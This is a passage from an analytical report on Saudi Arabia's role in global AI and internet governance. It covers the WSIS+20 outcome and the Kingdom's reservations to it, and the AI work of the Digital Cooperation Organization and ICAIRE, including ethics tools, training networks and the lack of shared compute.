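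On AI, the outcome document "notes" the approaches to international governance in the Global Digital Compact, a weaker word than the draft's "reaffirm". It asks UN agencies to find gaps in their AI training for developing countries and to set up research programmes and a fellowship for government officials. It also welcomes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but contains no rules for AI developers.

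Some of the changes between the draft and the outcome suited Saudi Arabia. The draft listed seven human rights instruments, including the covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights, neither of which Saudi Arabia has ratified. The outcome replaces most of the list with "other relevant human rights treaties". It also drops the call to refrain from online censorship, though it keeps the call to refrain from internet shutdowns. Other governments may have wanted the same changes, so the changes can't be attributed to Saudi Arabia alone.

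It lost on other points. The words "in accordance with national law" do not appear in the final paragraph, and the passage on privacy now cites the covenant on civil and political rights by name, which the draft did not. The draft had described the management of the internet as including "multilateral, transparent, democratic and multi-stakeholder processes", which is close to Alswaha's formula in Riyadh. The outcome calls internet governance "global and multi-stakeholder", though it still refers to what governments agreed in Geneva and Tunis, including on enhanced cooperation.

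Just before the Assembly adopted the text on 17 December 2025, a Saudi representative explained the Kingdom's position. The UN transcript does not name the speaker, who welcomed the outcome but recorded these reservations:

| Paragraphs | What they contain | Saudi objection |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 79 | Commitments to counter sexual and gender-based violence that technology enables or amplifies | Outside the agreed scope of WSIS |
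| 38 | Online health information, including on sexual and reproductive health and communicable diseases | Outside the agreed scope of WSIS |
| 27 and 64 | Support for "community networks" as a way to extend internet access | No agreed definition from the ITU, and not discussed at the original summit |
| No numbers given | References to treaties that Saudi Arabia has not joined | They create no new legal obligations for the Kingdom |

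The objection to community networks doesn't fit with the others. Residents or local groups usually build and run these networks, often where commercial operators see no profit. The outcome credits them with helping to connect remote areas, which is one of Alswaha's own aims. The only reason the Saudi speaker gave was the lack of a definition. Such networks also operate partly outside the usual system of licensed telecoms companies, which may matter to a government that wants states to keep control of their technical frameworks.

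The scope objection is also weak for paragraphs 11 and 79, since both are about violence committed through technology or made worse by it.

Even so, the Saudi list was shorter than some. Iran dissociated itself from the human rights section, and Russia rejected the paragraph on protecting journalists and independent media. The United States opposed references to the Global Digital Compact and the UN's new scientific panel on AI, and criticised the AI fellowship as more bureaucracy. Saudi Arabia named no paragraph on AI, the IGF or freedom of expression, but its statement included a broader reservation about anything "not consistent with national policies", which leaves it considerable discretion.

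### The Arab Group's position on AI

Saudi Arabia took the same approach to AI in the Arab Group statement of June 2026, which Alwasil delivered at a General Assembly meeting with the scientific panel's co-chairs. Besides the central role for member states, he asked for respect for each country's right to make its own AI policy. The Saudi Press Agency's English report, which Alriyadh Daily carried, calls this a "sovereign right", while the Arabic report in Okaz says only "right".

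Alwasil also wanted continued dialogue with companies, academics and civil society. He wanted ethical frameworks that protect privacy and human rights while taking account of "cultural specificities and societal values". He named disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks as risks, and called for the transfer of technology and knowledge to narrow the gap between countries.

So governments would consult non-governmental groups but make the decisions themselves. This position is common at the UN and defensible, because only governments can pass laws or ratify treaties. It is harder to reconcile with the Riyadh Declaration's call for international oversight and audits. If every state has the right to set its own policy, an outside body can audit a country's AI systems only with that country's permission. Neither Alwasil nor Alswaha has explained how states could keep that right under international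 oversight.

### A voice for governments or for citizens?

Alswaha often speaks for the Global South, but people use that phrase to ask for two different things: equal standing for the governments of developing countries, and a say for the people who live there, including those who disagree with their governments.

The argument for having governments write the rules starts with who can afford to attend the meetings. A large technology company can send staff to every consultation on AI, while a small country's ministry may have nobody to send. If companies can take part alongside governments, the countries that already dominate AI can be represented twice, by their government and by their companies. Global Partners Digital (2025), which followed the WSIS+20 talks, reported that this worried members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, who thought governments and industry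 in the Global North were increasingly shaping decisions that affect them.

India supported the IGF's open format but wanted states to have the primary role in global decisions. Cuba asked for stronger intergovernmental spaces where developing countries could carry out their responsibilities, according to the UN transcript of that morning's debate. Governments also have powers that campaigners lack, such as taxing a foreign platform, refusing a data centre or pooling their money to buy computing power.

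The argument for including citizens is that a government may gain influence abroad without its people gaining any. IT for Change, an Indian organisation, told the General Assembly about a worker who folds hand towels hundreds of times a day while wearing a head camera to produce AI training data. A trade ministry might see this work as a growing export industry. The worker may care more about pay and consent, and is unlikely to be heard unless someone outside government can raise those concerns. Governments also have an obvious reason not to mention their own abuses.

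Critics of civil society groups reply that nobody elected them and that many have their offices in London or New York. That is a fair point about some of the groups that protested over Riyadh, though Egyptian and Iraqi organisations also signed the December 2024 statement. Activists in developing countries don't simply repeat Western priorities either. IT for Change wanted technology companies to pay a levy for digital infrastructure and every country to have the right to tax digital services from abroad, proposals that many G77 governments would agree with.

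The two demands can be combined. The WSIS+20 outcome asks the IGF to work on setting up a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that negotiators had weakened the language on a segment for governments. European countries and others had wanted to keep the forum open. The wording is a compromise, and its value will depend on who sets the agenda and whether everyone present can speak freely.

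Saudi Arabia has made a serious case for the first demand, but its record on the second is poor. The Riyadh forum is the clearest example, because one of the people who could not attend safely was a Saudi who wanted to talk about Saudi law. Alswaha's figures for the AI divide include everyone in the Global South, but the Kingdom's negotiating positions mainly protect the freedom of governments there.

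## What do the Digital Cooperation Organization and ICAIRE do about AI?

In Riyadh, Alswaha cited two institutions as evidence that Saudi Arabia is acting on the AI divide. The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) is an intergovernmental body with 16 member states, and AI is only part of its work. The International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) is a Saudi centre that works with UNESCO. Alswaha has a direct role in the DCO, while ICAIRE is closer to SDAIA than to his ministry.

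### Who runs the DCO?

Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia founded the DCO in November 2020. Alswaha's ministry announced the launch, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Launches 5-Member Digital Cooperation Organization*. He chaired the first ministerial meeting in April 2021, around the time Nigeria and Oman joined, as the Oman Observer's *DCO to support regional digital economy* reported. Bangladesh, Cyprus, Djibouti, The Gambia, Ghana, Greece, Morocco, Qatar and Rwanda have joined since.

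The DCO's charter appears in the law by which the Republic of Cyprus ratified it, *Ο περί του Καταστατικού Χάρτη του Οργανισμού Ψηφιακής Συνεργασίας (Κυρωτικός) Νόμος* (2023). The DCO's highest authority is a Council of communications ministers or their equivalents, so the Saudi seat comes with Alswaha's job. Each member has one vote, and the Council must be unanimous to admit a state, set contributions or amend the charter, so any member can block these decisions.

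Saudi Arabia's influence in the Digital Cooperation Organization comes from hosting its permanent headquarters in Riyadh and from the posts it holds. Okaz reported that Deemah AlYahya, the Secretary-General, won a second four-year term on Saudi Arabia's nomination. The charter allows only two terms. Saudi Arabia chaired the Executive Committee in 2025, chairs it again in 2026, and takes over the Council's rotating presidency in 2027.

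It is less clear how much each member pays. Every member contributes something, and Bahrain pays $50,000 a year, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain set to ratify Digital Cooperation Organisation charter*. If all 16 members paid the same, the total would be $800,000, which is very little for a permanent secretariat with programmes in several countries. Some members probably pay much more. Saudi Arabia is the most likely one, but neither the charter nor the ministers' declarations give its share.

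The DCO also raises money from observers, which include companies, universities and civil society groups. Observers in the top category must pay at least $500,000 a year in cash, according to the DCO, or ten times Bahrain's contribution. Non-members have no vote in the Council, but a company paying that much can reasonably expect the DCO to listen to its views.

### The 800 million and the billion

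In December 2024, Alswaha said the DCO represented 800 million people, or a tenth of humanity. This is the combined population of its member states and matches the organisation's own figure.

Okaz reported Alswaha as saying in his Geneva speech in July 2026 that Saudi Arabia's partnership with the UN and its role in founding the DCO help give more than a billion people access to the best AI capabilities. That figure comes from Saudi accounts of the speech and does not appear in the UN transcript. The DCO still had 16 members, and in January 2026 its summary of its 2025 annual report gave their population as "over 800 million".

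Expansion may explain some of the difference. In late August the Council approved eight candidates: Albania, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Lebanon, Palestine, Syria and Zambia. If all eight join, the DCO would represent about 980 million people, according to the DCO's *Eight Countries to Join the Digital Cooperation Organization in Landmark Expansion* (2026), but each must first complete its own accession procedures. Alswaha may have rounded up a total he expected, or also counted people reached through Saudi work with the UN.

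Admitting China would have taken the total far past a billion. China applied in early 2026, and one member state described its admission as almost certain, according to *China, Palestine among six countries seeking DCO membership* (Hossain, 2026). But China was not among the eight countries approved in August.

Neither number measures how many people have gained access to AI through the DCO. The 800 million includes people in member countries such as Bangladesh, whether or not a DCO programme has reached them.

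### The DCO's AI work

Ministers described most of this work in two declarations, adopted at the Dead Sea in Jordan in February 2025 and in Kuwait City a year later. The table shows the status of the work as of the second declaration.

| Item | Does it bind members? | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Center of Excellence | No duties announced | No users named |
| Principles for Ethical AI | Adopted "as a reference" | Basis for the DCO's other ethics tools |
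| AI Ethics Evaluator | No | Ministers welcomed its "deployment" but named no users |
| AI readiness toolkit (AI-REAL) | No | Pilots in Ghana, Jordan and Kuwait; web portal running in eight member states |
| Ethical AI Guidebook for Policymakers | No | Endorsed in February 2026; no users named |

The DCO's members chose not to make their AI rules binding. Under the charter, a unanimous Council decision on a matter of substance binds every member, while a majority decision does not bind those who did not support it. According to the DCO's *Ethical AI*, members adopted the seven Principles unanimously, so they could have created obligations. The DCO's February 2025 declaration made the Principles a guide for national frameworks instead. They cover accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy, environmental impact, social benefit and human oversight. Each country can apply them in its own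 way, and a government could adopt them without changing a law.

Alswaha mentioned the Generative AI Center of Excellence twice in his Riyadh speech. The Council had launched it as an initiative in January 2024, and AlYahya launched it again that September at a Saudi AI summit. She said it would turn member states from consumers of generative AI into producers, and that Saudi Arabia was "championing" it. The DCO's launch announcement (2024) gave no budget, computing capacity or site.

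Neither declaration mentions the centre, although both list many smaller projects, including one on electronic waste. The centre was a Saudi-backed AI project, and the declaration that ministers adopted in Kuwait was on responsible AI, so they would probably have mentioned the centre if it had produced a model or trained a group of engineers. It may still be operating, since ministers did not have to list every project.

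The DCO developed the AI Ethics Evaluator with the consultancy Access Partnership and launched it in Geneva in July 2025. A company or ministry answers questions about its AI system under six categories of risk, and the tool produces a visual profile with recommendations. The DCO's account of the launch (2025) describes no outside check on the answers and no penalty for ignoring the recommendations, so AlYahya's claim that the tool turned members' shared values into "real, enforceable action" overstates what a self-assessment can do. The tool could still help a developer who wants to find problems, as checklists do in other fields.

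The readiness toolkit has the best evidence of use. It is meant to help governments plan national AI policy, including infrastructure and training. Within a year, it grew from a pilot in three countries to a portal in eight. It could save a small ministry with no AI specialists months of work. The DCO's *Kuwait Declaration* (2026) does not report what the eight governments did with the portal, and ministers only encouraged the other members to use it.

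The declarations mostly use verbs like "welcome", "commend" and "encourage", as did earlier statements such as the Riyadh AI Call for Action. DCO members signed that text in September 2022, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration* reported. Alswaha announced the Riyadh Declaration, a separate text, two years later. In September 2025, DCO ministers met in New York and called for digital technology to serve prosperity and peace, "not for exclusion and fragmentation", according to the DCO's *High level Ministerial Dialogue on Digital Cooperation JOINT STATEMENT* (2025).

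### ICAIRE and UNESCO's Recommendation

In his Riyadh speech, Alswaha credited SDAIA and UNESCO with launching ICAIRE and said it would help deliver honest, harmless and helpful AI. Alghamdi, SDAIA's president, gave a slightly different account at a panel the same day. According to Digital Watch's *High-Level Session 3* (2024), he said that the Saudi government had established the centre and that UNESCO had recognised it as a global and regional partner on AI ethics.

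Alghamdi's version is closer to the legal position. UNESCO's General Conference approved ICAIRE as a "category 2" centre in November 2023. Such centres work under UNESCO's auspices by agreement with the host government, but they are not legally part of UNESCO. The host normally pays for them, and UNESCO normally has a seat on the governing board. The status allows Saudi Arabia to present ICAIRE as a UNESCO partner, but it doesn't make ICAIRE's research UNESCO's own or give the centre any authority over other countries.

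ICAIRE works in the field covered by UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which member states adopted in November 2021. Under the Recommendation, governments should protect human rights and privacy, keep people responsible for what AI systems do, and not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. It is not a treaty, and governments that ignore it face no penalty. Centres like ICAIRE can support it through research and training, but governments have to put it into practice.

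Alghamdi described Saudi Arabia as an early adopter of the Recommendation. UNESCO's members adopted it together, so what each country has done with it is more informative. He pointed to a national ethics framework announced in 2022, under which SDAIA had given badges to 20 public and private bodies, partly based on surveys. He also said that Saudi Arabia was among ten countries to have completed UNESCO's readiness assessment, which looks at a country's laws, institutions and skills. Completing the assessment shows that a government was willing to be examined, but it does not show that the country's AI systems meet the Recommendation.

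These are mostly SDAIA's achievements at home. In their remarks on ICAIRE that day, neither Alghamdi nor Alswaha named a study it had published or a course it had taught, or said how many people from other countries it had trained. Because SDAIA leads Saudi AI policy and launched ICAIRE, the centre would find it hard to criticise Saudi uses of AI in any research it does on ethics. This matters for a foreign ministry looking for advice on surveillance.

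### The training network proposed in New York

On 23 September 2025, ICAIRE hosted an event with Saudi Arabia and Kenya during the General Assembly in New York, where a plan for ICAIRE to train people abroad came up. The UN's digital technology office supported the event, and its head, the Secretary-General's envoy for technology, invited governments to create AI training centres and offered to include them in a UN-supported network. The network would coordinate help from universities, companies and governments, much of it in kind, such as teaching.

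Saudi Arabia, Kenya, China, India, Kazakhstan and Trinidad and Tobago "committed to exploring" such centres, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* (2025). Cisco, Oracle and WorldQuant University offered to work with the network on skills training. The organisers wanted a charter for the network in time for the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026.

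ICAIRE was one of six possible contributors. The others were Fudan University's AI governance centre in China, the African Institute for Capacity Development in Kenya, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, a planned centre in Kazakhstan, and the University of the West Indies' AI centre, which serves the Caribbean. So although ICAIRE hosted the meeting, it would be an equal member rather than the hub. That is probably better for the countries that need training, because a student in Barbados, for example, could learn from a Caribbean university and wouldn't depend on one foreign government.

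The plan was more specific than most UN language on capacity-building, since it named institutions and set a deadline for a charter. But a promise to explore was a weak commitment, and the announcement gave no budget, number of places or starting date for courses. The plan also relied on voluntary contributions, so donors could withdraw if their priorities changed. The account does not name Alswaha. SDAIA's vice president, Sami Muqeem, spoke for Saudi Arabia and said the discussion was "not about abstract principles, but about action".

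### Skills, compute and a say in the rules

The DCO's clearest results in skills training have little to do with AI. Its WE-Elevate programme helps women who run small businesses to sell online. By February 2026 it had trained more than 5,000 businesses in Rwanda, Morocco, Nigeria and The Gambia and brought over 1,000 onto e-commerce platforms. A year earlier it had reached about 120 women.

The DCO's economic claims are weaker. Its annual report summary credits WE-Elevate with having "unlocked an estimated $3.4B in GDP potential". Divided among 5,000 businesses, that would be $680,000 each, which is implausible as a result of the training so far. The Kuwait Declaration describes the same figure as the most that "could be unlocked" across all member states, so it is a projection. The figures for the DCO's results come from the DCO itself. The UN published a friendly video message from Guterres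 to the DCO's 2026 assembly, but it was a greeting and did not evaluate those results.

The DCO gives its smaller members some real influence over rules. AlYahya argues that "rules written without you are rules you inherit rather than shape", and few governments in Africa or South Asia would disagree. In Kuwait, ministers approved a model agreement on digital trade that any member can adapt for its own negotiations. This could help a country like Djibouti, which may have few trade lawyers who specialise in data, when it negotiates with a much larger partner. Saudi Arabia and Pakistan also co-chair a group of states at the UN that promotes digital cooperation. These efforts help members arrive at talks with a common position, though they don't give them a vote on how American or Chinese companies build AI.

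The largest gap in the DCO's work is compute, the divide Alswaha stresses most. Neither declaration sets up a way for members to share processing power or buy it together. The 2025 text mentions "computing capabilities" once, in a list of things that can help development. The Kuwait Declaration endorses "resource sharing" without specifying whether that includes chips or data centres.

The DCO would be a sensible place to start. Its member states already share digital government systems through the IMPACT platform, which Saudi Arabia champions, and ministers singled out the cooperation between Saudi Arabia, Djibouti and Nigeria. Alswaha could use the platform to offer members a fixed amount of Saudi computing capacity at a published price. He would not need a UN resolution or a new institution, and Saudi Arabia will hold the DCO Council's presidency in 2027.
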